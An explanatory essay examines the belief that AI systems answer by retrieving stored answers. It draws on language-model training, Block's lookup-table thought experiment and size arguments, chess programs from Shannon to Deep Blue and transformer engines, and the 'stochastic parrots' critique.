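# The belief that AI systems look up stored answers

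## What it would mean for a machine to work by lookup

In a 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, the most common view was that ChatGPT answers a question by looking up an exact answer in a database. The lookup belief is the more general idea that AI systems answer by retrieving what somebody stored in them. It is a natural guess, because search engines and library catalogues work roughly that way and most people used those long before they used a chatbot. If a system can only retrieve, it cannot discover anything, and it cannot be much more dangerous than the sources it retrieves from. How far the belief is true depends on the system and, more than one might expect, on what "looking up" means.

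### What a language model is

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, or token. A token may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. A neural network is a long calculation. This one takes in text coded as numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers, layer after layer, using its own adjustable numbers, called weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. For any stretch of text, the network outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

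The network's weights start out random, so its predictions are nonsense. Developers then train it on an enormous collection of text. Suppose one passage reads "The capital of France is Paris". Before the last word, the network assigns some probability to "Paris", and the penalty for that step is minus the logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. A procedure called gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, and shifts all the weights a little that way. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes an entry for France, and the weights that shift on this sentence are also used for sentences about football and tax law, so later shifts can disturb the effects of earlier ones. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*,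 describes the result as an approximation to how language continues in a given context, "not a table of canned completions".

Developers usually then train the model on examples of instructions carried out well and on human ratings of its answers. Lin stresses that this training changes the same weights rather than adding a filter to them. After that, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, including during conversations.

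The network produces an answer one token at a time. It computes the probabilities for the next token, and a small routine picks one, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes about 400 runs.

"Predicts the next token" describes the model's task but doesn't settle whether the model looks things up. A model can get the same low penalty in training through memorization, the ability to reproduce particular items of the training data, or through generalization, the use of a general procedure that also gives correct results on inputs that were not in the training data. One model can do both, on different material.

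### Three places where information can sit

Lin separates three kinds of memory that users tend to confuse. The first is the model's weights, which Lin calls a lossy and biased compression of the training data. The second is the context, the text the model is currently processing, which includes the conversation so far, the company's standing instructions and any document the user has pasted in. The context has a maximum length, and text beyond that limit has no effect on the answer. The third is outside stores such as web pages, company databases and saved notes about the user, which the model can use only after the product copies something from them into the context.

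In external search, the product sends a query to the web or a database, fetches documents and copies their text into the model's input. So a chatbot that searches the web does look things up, and the people in the poll were partly right about such products. But the model still writes the answer token by token, computing from text that includes the fetched pages. It may paraphrase them faithfully, mix them with information from its weights, or garble them. Lin reports that adding search results improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent on FreshQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about recent events.

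A reader usually cannot tell from an answer's wording whether a fact came from the model or from a search, unless the product shows its links. Anyone testing whether the model itself looks up stored answers has to switch off search first.

### Three versions of the belief

People who say that AI "just looks things up" can mean different things, and evidence that refutes one of these claims may not bear on the others.

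In literal lookup, a system finds the stored answer to the question asked and returns it. In its purest form, the store is a lookup table, a list that pairs each possible input with a ready answer. Programmers do use such tables. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, gives the standard example in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008). A program that needs products of numbers up to 100 can multiply each time or keep a table of 10,000 ready products. From outside, the two look the same. For ten-digit numbers, the table would need about 8 × 10^19 entries, far more than any model has weights. If a system consistently multiplied random ten-digit numbers correctly, that would count against literal lookup, provided the system was not passing the problem to a calculator.

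Recombination is the claim that the system pieces together fragments and patterns of its training text without working anything out. Fresh wording is not evidence against this claim, since a system that recombined text would also produce it. Lin, who thinks the lookup-table picture is wrong, says that most outputs are recombinations of patterns learned across many sources. This does not necessarily support the claim, because "pattern" can be stretched to include a method for carrying digits in a sum. The part about not working anything out can be tested. Finding intermediate results inside the network on which the final answer depends would count against it. So would correct answers to long problems whose steps have to fit together, if splicing similar texts would give wrong answers.

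Limited reach is the claim that the system does well only on tasks close to those it was trained on. Such a system could still compute, just as a pupil who can do long division but not word problems is still calculating. Success on tasks far from the training data would be evidence against limited reach, and so would steady accuracy when a tester changes the names, numbers or wording of a familiar problem. But "close" has no agreed measure and companies rarely publish their training data, so after each success a defender of the claim can usually say that the task was close to the training data after all.

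### Block's machine

No real system holds open conversation purely by looking up stored answers, but philosophers have developed an imaginary one in detail. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a chess machine that played from a dictionary of all positions, and in 1956 he and John McCarthy sketched the conversational equivalent. Ned Block gave the full version in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

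Block argued against a view he drew from the Turing Test, Alan Turing's proposal that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. On that view, intelligence, in the sense of having any thought or reason at all, is a matter of behaviour. Block first made the view as strong as he could. He dropped the judge, because judges are easy to fool. He also required the capacity to respond sensibly instead of actual performance, because a paralysed person, or a clever one pretending to be stupid, still has that capacity. The strengthened view was that anything able to respond sensibly to whatever someone types is intelligent.

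Block then described a machine with that ability. A person could type only finitely many sequences of sentences in an hour, because typing speed and the number of keys are limited. A very large, well-funded team goes through all of these sequences and keeps those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team models them on one person, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. The machine stores the resulting list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence. Because it picks at random, it can reply differently to the same opening on different days, so variation in chatbots' answers is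 not evidence against lookup.

No judge can expose this machine within the hour. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, posting as NedBlock (2010), argued that even a question about a theory the programmers had never heard of would fail, because they have a response to every sequence of letters a judge could type, and one of those sequences will be the theory. Questions about the news would not expose it for certain either, since its replies could imitate someone who has been out of touch for years, like Robinson Crusoe.

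Yet Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, the pun is on the tape because one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine with a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. He denies that, by the same reasoning, the intelligence of any computer program would belong to its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to its parents. His machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, though he admits that he cannot say much about what the richness consists of.

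Block concludes that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation while only one of them was intelligent, so intelligence depends partly on how behaviour is produced. His argument depends heavily on the reader agreeing that the lookup machine is no more intelligent than a toaster. Someone who thinks intelligence is only a matter of behaviour can disagree, and Block offers examples against that view rather than a proof. A narrower point is more useful for assessing the lookup belief, and it doesn't depend on the meaning of "intelligence". As a matter of logic, no number of good answers can show that a machine is not reading them from a list.

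### How big the list would be

A conversation of 100 words takes well under a minute. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 20,000^100, or about 10^430, possible strings of that length. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so listing every string, with one on each atom, would take about 10^350 universes.

Most of those strings are gibberish, and dropping them shortens the list a great deal, but not enough. A common estimate puts the information in English at about five bits per word, equivalent to an average of 32 plausible options for each word. That leaves about 2^500 plausible strings of 100 words, or 3 × 10^150. Block considered an hour-long test of 100 sentences and, after a deliberately arbitrary cut to keep only sentences that mean something, arrived at 10^1500 strings. *GAZP vs. GLUT* counts 7.6 × 10^585 entries for twenty remarks of ten words each, even in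 Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words.

Block knew that the machine seemed physically impossible, but he did not think this weakened his argument. His opponents were making a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and a physically impossible machine can refute such a claim as long as it is not self-contradictory. He also suggested ways the machine might be physically possible. Perhaps matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, so the tapes could fit in a space the size of a head.

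### Replies from size

At a conference in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence could be defined as the capacity to respond sensibly by means that avoid the exponential explosion, in which each added sentence multiplies the size of the task. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on what goes on inside. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, human brains may fail it, because they may only postpone the explosion for long enough. If postponing it is enough, a more compact variant of his machine may pass.

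In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted that Block was logically right, then asked how much more we must assume to infer a machine's inner workings from its behaviour.

A machine can easily store answers to a fixed set of questions, so passing a test whose questions the builder knew in advance is no evidence against lookup. A test is more informative if the tester chooses openings at random from everything a person might say. If a machine could cope with fewer than half of all possible openings, the probability that it would cope with at least three quarters of k random ones is below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000 trials. A random sample therefore supports a conclusion about the whole space of openings, and a machine that passed by lookup would need stored answers for a good part of that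 space.

The other part is a limit on storage. Shieber assumes the machine can use the entire universe as memory, with one bit in the smallest volume that physics seems to allow. Rounded up generously, that comes to 10^200 bits. The longest conversation such a store could cover is the base-2 logarithm of its size, about 670 bits. At five bits a word, that is around 140 words, or less than a minute of conversation. Even if the universe could hold a thousand orders of magnitude more, the limit would rise only to about 800 words. To address the possibility that matter is infinitely divisible, Shieber cites work in quantum gravity that caps the information in a region by its surface area, however finely the matter inside it divides.

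A memory as wide as the universe would also need billions of years to send back a reply. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) therefore limited the store to a size that a signal at the speed of light could cross in time to reply. This cuts the longest test the machine could pass from about 37 seconds to about 27. A store one mile in radius, at a more realistic terabit per cubic centimetre, would hold enough answers for less than six seconds.

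The same calculation works for a language model. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 44, and 44 bits is about nine words of English. If a model of that size talks sensibly for ten minutes on subjects the tester picks on the spot, it is not reading from a list of conversations. This result is about as firm as any on the subject, and it rules out literal lookup as a general account of chatbots.

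### What a small program must contain

A table of every conversation up to some length is finite, so a computer could in principle converse by lookup. Scott Aaronson, a theorist of computation, argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that nobody can therefore prove machine conversation impossible by showing that no program for it exists. A sceptic would have to claim that any program able to pass a Turing test must grow exponentially with the test's length, as the table does. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that claim in 2011. Language models have since made it very hard to defend, because they converse at length and are far too small to hold such a table.

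Aaronson then reports an argument that other writers had made against John Searle, whose "Chinese room" is another imaginary case of fluent conversation without understanding. They said that to explain how a compact program converses, one has to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and has some capacity to learn and reason, as one would expect of a mind. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. It implies that a huge table and a small program with identical behaviour would differ in whether they are conscious, only because of how their size grows with the length of the conversation. Aaronson's caution seems right. Compactness shows that a program does something other than store answers, but not what it does, and many mechanisms unlike a mind could also be compact.

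To reduce the memory his machine needed, Block suggested combining a fairly small stock of recorded conversations with the tricks of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA searched each message for key words such as "father" and replied with a stock phrase or a rearranged version of the user's sentence. When nothing matched, it used lines like "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A program with many more such tricks would still be far smaller than a table of conversations. Counting strings cannot show whether a language model is such a program, which is roughly the recombination claim.

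### Where the table came from

*GAZP vs. GLUT* (the "generalized anti-zombie principle" versus the "giant lookup table") makes a different complaint, and is concerned more with consciousness than with intelligence. A table that happens to contain a person's exact replies is extremely improbable, so Yudkowsky asks how it came to exist. If someone computed it from a description of a human brain, he argues, its talk originates with that computation, and the table is like a mobile phone relaying a caller's words. If someone picked it out of a bin of random tables because it sounded human, the talk originates with whatever did the picking. Block would hardly disagree, since he credits the puns to the programmers. But he holds that a table produced by cosmic accident would be just as stupid, and Yudkowsky also thinks that a table drawn by pure chance would not be conscious.

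The question also applies to language models, because their abilities also came from somewhere. Years before such systems worked well, Yudkowsky mentioned a chatbot that "processes and remixes" what people have written about consciousness, and said that the consciousness to be found there is that of the people who wrote the original text. We can similarly ask whether the work behind an ordinary chatbot answer was done by a person whose text went into the training data, or happens in the network as it runs. Sometimes it will be some of each. Since a model's origins are on record, at least for the company that trained it, people can investigate this by searching the training data for the answer or by examining the network.

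### When behaviour is good evidence

All of the arguments from size assume that questions range over everything a person could type, but in practice many people ask the same things. A modest store of ready answers could cover a fair share of real questions, so a user who has only asked for capital cities and pasta recipes has seen little evidence against literal lookup. Published tests have a similar weakness. Their questions and answers get onto the web and from there into the training data, a problem known as contamination, and a high score may then reflect stored answers.

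Shieber argues that if the tester in a demonstration keeps to a line of conversation that the machine's builders prepared for, the transcript looks exactly like a real success. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the tester chose the questions and whether anyone could have known them beforehand, which the transcript doesn't show. He concludes that the only way to be sure a demonstration was not "cooked" is to do the testing oneself.

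## Chess computers

Before Block's machine, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described a chess dictionary and rejected it in the same paragraph. The paper set out how a general-purpose computer might play a tolerably good game. The dictionary would list every possible position with the right move beside it, so the machine would only have to find the current position and make the move. Shannon estimated the length of the list by counting the ways to place all 32 pieces on the 64 squares, treating identical pieces as interchangeable, which gives 64!/(32! × 8!² × 2!⁶), or roughly 10^43. If each entry took up a single atom of silicon, the store would be about 70 kilometres across. That is too large to build in practice, though far smaller than a table of conversations, which would not fit in the universe.

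Calculating every line of play to the end of the game is also impractical. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10^120. A machine that calculated a million lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

### Search and evaluation

Shannon proposed instead to look a few moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions were. His formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king counts 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. The formula takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. Shannon called the half-point and tenth-point values rough estimates, and he knew that rules like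 these hold only on average.

To choose a move, the program assumes that the opponent will make the reply that scores worst for the program. Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. The program tries all nine pairs and scores the resulting positions. The scores below are invented, except the lowest in each row, which matches the worked diagram in Shannon's paper.

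| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | +9, −7, +2 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +3 | −6 |

Move B could win a queen if Black replied badly, but White would lose seven points after a good reply, so the program plays A. Programmers call this rule minimax because Black minimizes the score and White maximizes it. To look further ahead, the program scores the positions at the end of longer sequences of moves and works backwards, choosing the best move for each player in turn.

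The program needs the rules and the formula, but it does not need to have processed the position before. In Block's machine, one of the programmers had already thought of every reply. Shannon points out that the designer of a chess program could, in principle, work out its moves by hand, but that this would take far too long. Given equal time, the machine might well play better than its designer. So the program can make moves that nobody had thought of before it computed them.

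Shannon did not expect much from a program that examined every line of play. Looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at a million positions a second. The formula is also unreliable in the middle of an exchange, when one side is briefly a queen ahead. He proposed that the program follow checks and captures further than other moves, skip pointless lines, and score a position only once any exchange was over. Chess engines have worked broadly this way for most of their history.

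### Where chess programs do look things up

Shannon also wanted to store a few hundred standard openings in the machine's memory, which it would follow until its opponent departed from them. He thought this "hardly 'cheating'", since masters play the opening from memory too. Programmers call such a list an opening book. A program that finds the current position in its book plays the recommended move without calculating.

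The other store, the endgame tablebase, records the result, with best play, of every position that has only a few pieces left. A computer builds it backwards from checkmate. It first lists all the positions with the chosen pieces and marks those in which, say, Black is checkmated. It then marks every position from which White can move into one of those, and after that every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to a marked one. It repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing new. After doing the same for positions in which White is checkmated, it records the remaining positions as draws.

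An endgame table for a king and queen against a king lists fewer than 40,000 positions once symmetrical duplicates are removed. There are about 26 billion positions with five pieces, including the kings, and they fit in a gigabyte. The seven-piece tables, completed in 2018, cover 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position after compression. Eight-piece tables, which are still in progress, would cover 38 quadrillion positions and take up an estimated two petabytes. A partial table from 2025 covers only 1.3 per cent of the eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games. Each extra piece has recently multiplied the number of positions by about a hundred, and a game starts with 32 pieces.

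A chess program that reads its move from a tablebase is literally looking up a stored answer. The tables include forced wins that take more than 500 moves, and they show that some endings players had believed drawn are wins. No person supplied these answers; a computer worked them out and then stored them. They contradict one argument for why a machine that only retrieves cannot come up with anything new, which is that somebody must have known the answer first.

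### What Deep Blue had stored

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in New York in May 1997. It had 480 purpose-built chips that generated and scored chess positions. IBM advertised a speed of 200 million positions a second, but Deep Blue averaged 126 million in the long searches of the match. At that rate, it could examine more than 20 billion positions in the usual three minutes a move. Its scoring formula covered about 8,000 features of a position, compared with a handful in Shannon's example.

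Deep Blue's engineers built these features in and adjusted their values, with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin; the machine did not learn them by playing. Benjamin spent much of his time forcing it into blocked positions. He wanted it to use "levers", pawn moves that open such positions up, and he recalled that the team may have set the value of levers unusually high to make sure it did.

Deep Blue had two opening books. One was an ordinary book of a few thousand positions. A program built the other, called the extended book, from a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. For each of several million positions from the first 30 or so moves of those games, the program rated the moves that grandmasters had played. The rating depended on how often they had played the move, how strong those players were, how recently they had played it, how the games ended, and whether annotators had praised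 or criticized the move.

Deep Blue used these ratings to add a bonus of up to half a pawn to a well-rated move or subtract points from a poorly rated one, and then searched as usual. If the search found something clearly better than the customary move, it could play that instead. It moved without searching only when a bonus was unusually large, which saved time for later. In one game of its 1996 match with Kasparov, a configuration error left Deep Blue with no opening book, but the extended book still kept it in line with established theory until move 13.

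### Game 2

Deep Blue won the second game of the 1997 match in 45 moves, and the record shows where its moves came from.

| Deep Blue's moves | Source |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Opening book |
| 10 to 17 | Extended book, without a search |
| 18 and 19 | Search, with bonuses of 0.17 and 0.09 of a pawn for the grandmasters' move |
| 20 to 45 | Search alone |

So Deep Blue looked up 17 moves and calculated 28, two of them slightly influenced by past games. Kasparov had tried to prevent even this much lookup. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich write in *A new era* that just before the game he chose a variation that the computer would not find in its database of openings. But grandmaster games had followed the line for longer than his plan allowed, and Kasparov's first new move came at move 19. After that Deep Blue had only its search and its formula, and it played what many people consider its best chess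 of the match. Benjamin traced its move 26, a pawn advance, to his laboratory work on levers.

At move 36, Deep Blue could have sent its queen forward to win pawns, as players expected a computer to do. Instead it exchanged a pair of pawns, and at move 37 it placed a bishop on e4, which ended Black's last chance of active play. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), Kasparov said that he knew how computers played but could not explain the bishop move, and he suggested that human players might have been making the moves for the machine.

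Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation was obvious to anyone who wrote chess programs. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of the usual three. Its preferred line changed repeatedly in that time, and the score of the queen move dropped as the search went deeper. The bishop move kept the extra material without giving Black compensation, and the search could find all of this. Later programs support this account, since a private list of answers in Deep Blue would not have helped them. According to ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the engines Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8 all choose the same pawn exchange at move 36, although the queen move was also playable if White followed it with the bishop.

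Deep Blue also made a mistake at the end that allowed Kasparov to draw, but he resigned after move 45. He could have drawn by perpetual check, a series of checks that the other king cannot escape. The drawing line ran slightly beyond the depth of Deep Blue's search. A program that calculates a limited distance ahead should make this type of error, but a program that looks up moves in a complete list of correct ones would not.

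Kasparov's theory of a hidden grandmaster was wrong, as far as anyone has shown, but he was right to ask for printouts of the machine's calculations. A log of the search can show whether a move came from a list, a search or a person in another room, which no one can tell from the moves alone.

### Game 6

Lookup did decide the final game, which Kasparov lost in 19 moves. He played the Caro-Kann Defence, which he seldom used, and at move 7 he advanced a pawn to attack a knight. Deep Blue immediately gave up the knight for a pawn. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who had commented on the match for the audience, called the line "a well known book trap" in *1997 Rematch* and wrote that the machine "was told to sacrifice a Knight".

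Accounts differ on when Deep Blue was given the variation. Shapland (2022), a club player, writes in *Kasparov's ruin* that the programmers added it the day before the game. The chess columnist Paul Broekhuyse (2017), in *Garry Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, reports a dispute over whether they did so a day or a few weeks ahead. The Chess Connoisseur's *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'* (2009) summarizes an interview in which Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who worked for the Deep Blue team, said the team had worked on the variation that morning. Illescas was there, so his version probably deserves the most weight. But he gave it twelve years later, and "worked on" need not mean that the move was first added that day. All three accounts agree that people had prepared the line in advance.

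It is less clear why Kasparov allowed the sacrifice. Seirawan, Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two familiar moves in the wrong order. Kasparov said he expected Deep Blue to retreat its knight because computers tend to avoid speculative sacrifices, an explanation Broekhuyse finds bizarre. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he assumed that his seventh move was not in Deep Blue's opening book. If so, he was betting that Deep Blue would have to calculate, and that the benefit of the sacrifice lay too far ahead for it to find. The game did not test this, because Deep Blue did not need to calculate.

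Seirawan writes that Kasparov's eleventh move was new, so Deep Blue was presumably searching again from move 12 onwards, when its position was already overwhelming. The endgame tables did not matter in either of its wins, since both games ended with many pieces on the board.

### How people described the machine

Much of the press presented the match as a defence of human dignity. *Newsweek* put it on the cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Schaeffer and Plaat complained that reporters had invented a technological monster. They drew a comparison with the magician Harry Houdini instead, arguing that Deep Blue's engineers had created an illusion of intelligence and that the press had fallen for it.

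People who followed the games closely did not think Deep Blue looked up its moves, apart from openings. Schaeffer and Plaat found its opening preparation unsurprising, because anyone could buy hundreds of thousands of grandmaster games on CD. Seirawan thought the machine was not biased by earlier games and treated each position "as if it were unique". IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, credits "brute force computing power". Kasparov alternated between suspecting human intervention and admiring the machine, and a week after the match he wrote of its "very human sense of danger".

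Broekhuyse, writing twenty years later, says that such machines had no real grasp of chess. People sometimes confuse this complaint with the lookup belief, but a program can lack any grasp of the game, in whatever sense a critic intends, and still score billions of positions it has never stored. According to a later retelling, the Internet Chess Club's *The First Loss*, Deep Blue could process 200 million moves a second and store thousands of games, openings and endings. Deep Blue played the knight sacrifice from storage, but it calculated the bishop move in game 2.

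### Players that learn

People had written almost all of the chess knowledge in Deep Blue. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind laboratory introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. During play, a search uses these outputs to choose which lines to explore further. After each game, training adjusts the network's weights so that it better predicts the result and the moves that the search favored. Better predictions improve the search, and the moves it chooses become the next training examples.

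AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million weights and trained on 44 million games. At 80 positions a game, that is about 3.5 billion positions, or more than 100 for every weight, which is too many for the network to store as a list. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much of AlphaZero's strength came from the weights and how much from search. They used the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent. In their tournament, AlphaZero reached 2470 when it searched 400 simulated lines per move. Without this search, it reached 1777 by playing the move its network rated most probable, and 1992 by using only the network's estimates of who would win.

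In their main experiment, Ruoss and colleagues eliminated search during play altogether. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, ran for a twentieth of a second to estimate the probability of winning after that move. These 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years to compute. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. The largest version had 270 million weights. To play, a program uses the network to predict the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest value.

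This is a little like a tablebase, in that a search program did the hard work in advance. Unlike a tablebase, the network can also handle positions that were not in its data. In a test set of 1,000 games from a different month, 14.7 per cent of the boards also appeared in the training data, most of them from the first few moves, where many games share the same openings. The researchers left these in. In a second test set, of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33 per cent of the starting boards had appeared in training. The network solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. Memorizing every puzzle board it had seen would account for 133 of the roughly 9,540 it solved.

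Networks with 7 million weights or more did begin to memorize when trained on only 10,000 games, fitting the training positions at the expense of new ones. The effect disappeared with 100,000 games. The number of layers also mattered. In a smaller trial with the number of weights held constant, a 16-layer network solved 81.3 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 54.7 per cent for a two-layer network. A four-layer network did worse than either, so the trend is not smooth, but it is roughly what one would expect if the layers carry out successive steps of a calculation.

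The large network's rating depends on its opponents. It earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. In the researchers' tournament, Stockfish reached 2935 with about the same total time per position as it had used to label the data. By the usual formula, that gap means the network would score about one point in forty games against Stockfish. A chess master who reviewed its games found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than people do. The network is not given earlier moves and sometimes played aimlessly when it was winning easily, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among its top five moves when all of them looked certain to win.

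For comparison, Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from OpenAI that was not built for chess. It solved 66.5 per cent of the puzzles.

### Positions unlike any in the training data

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that their results rule out memorization, which seems right if memorization means literal lookup. The results leave open the possibility that the network can only handle positions similar to those it trained on, because new positions from ordinary games still resemble old ones. The researchers' program also gave the network only legal moves to choose from, so the network could not break the rules even if it had never learned them.

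Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, closed both gaps. They trained a network of the same size to name the best move directly, and let it name any move, legal or not. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as boards with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour, so the network had never seen anything like them. They then tested it on those boards and on stranger ones, including positions from Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, and boards they built themselves with up to 15 white knights.

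| Test positions | Legal moves | Same first choice as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of a type than a side starts with | 97% | 30% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 98% | 31% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| Up to 15 knights | 90% | 2% |

Shannon thought it trivial to make a machine play legal chess, because he planned to program the rules. He found that a program choosing legal moves at random was so bad that he could usually checkmate it in four or five moves. Legal play means more for this network, because it had to extract the rules from examples. On a set of puzzles with the unusual piece combinations, its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a pinned piece, which must stay put to shield the king. It handled the other 338 positions that contained a pinned piece correctly. With 15 knights on the board, it made a legal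 move nine times out of ten, and it is hard to see how fragments of remembered games would produce that result.

The network's ability to choose good moves transferred less well. The right-hand column overstates this somewhat, because a starting position has many good moves and Stockfish's top-ranked move is only one of them. On the puzzles, where usually a single move works, the network found the full solution almost as often with the unusual pieces (55 per cent) as with ordinary ones (59 per cent). With 15 knights, it rarely chose a move that Stockfish would.

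The same pattern held in whole games. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all instead of by checkmate. The network had trained only on standard chess, but in Horde it still made legal moves 96 per cent of the time and won 107 of its 500 games. That is more than a program that could not track the position would win, but it is a poor result.

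This is fair evidence for limited reach, at least in strategy, but the network's results against opponents on Lichess complicate it. Its Chess960 rating there was 1571, about the same as its standard rating of 1550. The researchers guess that Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, whereas human players depend on memorized openings, which don't help them in Chess960 either.

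## The "stochastic parrots" paper

The best-known name for the recombination claim comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where her co-author Angelina McMillan-Major also worked. Timnit Gebru had co-led Google's AI ethics team. The fourth author signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether"; Bender (2022) lists her as Margaret Mitchell in slides for a talk also called *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru nine days before the conference accepted the paper, after she refused to take her name off it.

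### The costs of scale

Most of the paper is about the drawbacks of making models bigger, and those parts would hold even if its account of how models work were wrong. The largest models it listed grew from 8.3 billion weights in 2019 to 1.57 trillion by early 2021. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that building one model, including an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. That case is extreme because of the search. A single training run of Google's BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across America. They also pointed out that people in the Maldives and Sudan face flooding from climate change, while nobody was building models of this size for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

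Bender and colleagues also criticised the training data. OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Another large dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which would also have removed much writing by LGBTQ people. The paper used the term "documentation debt" for the situation where a dataset is undocumented and has grown too large to document afterwards. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to gather only as much text as they could document, which would also have made it easier to test the belief that AI systems look up stored answers.

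The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) appears in a passage on why people trust fluent text. Listeners are used to working out what a speaker intends, and they do the same with a machine's output. But a language model, according to the paper, is "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, and nobody is accountable for the words. In one of the paper's examples of the harm, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew.

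### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) had already made the argument behind that passage in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). The paper grew out of a long quarrel on Twitter in 2018, which *To Dissect an Octopus* traces to a blog post.

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. Understanding, in their terms, is recovering i from e. They conclude that a system trained only to predict text has no way to learn how expressions relate to intents, because its training data contains only expressions.

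To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics. It learns to predict B's replies and notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and are more or less interchangeable. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

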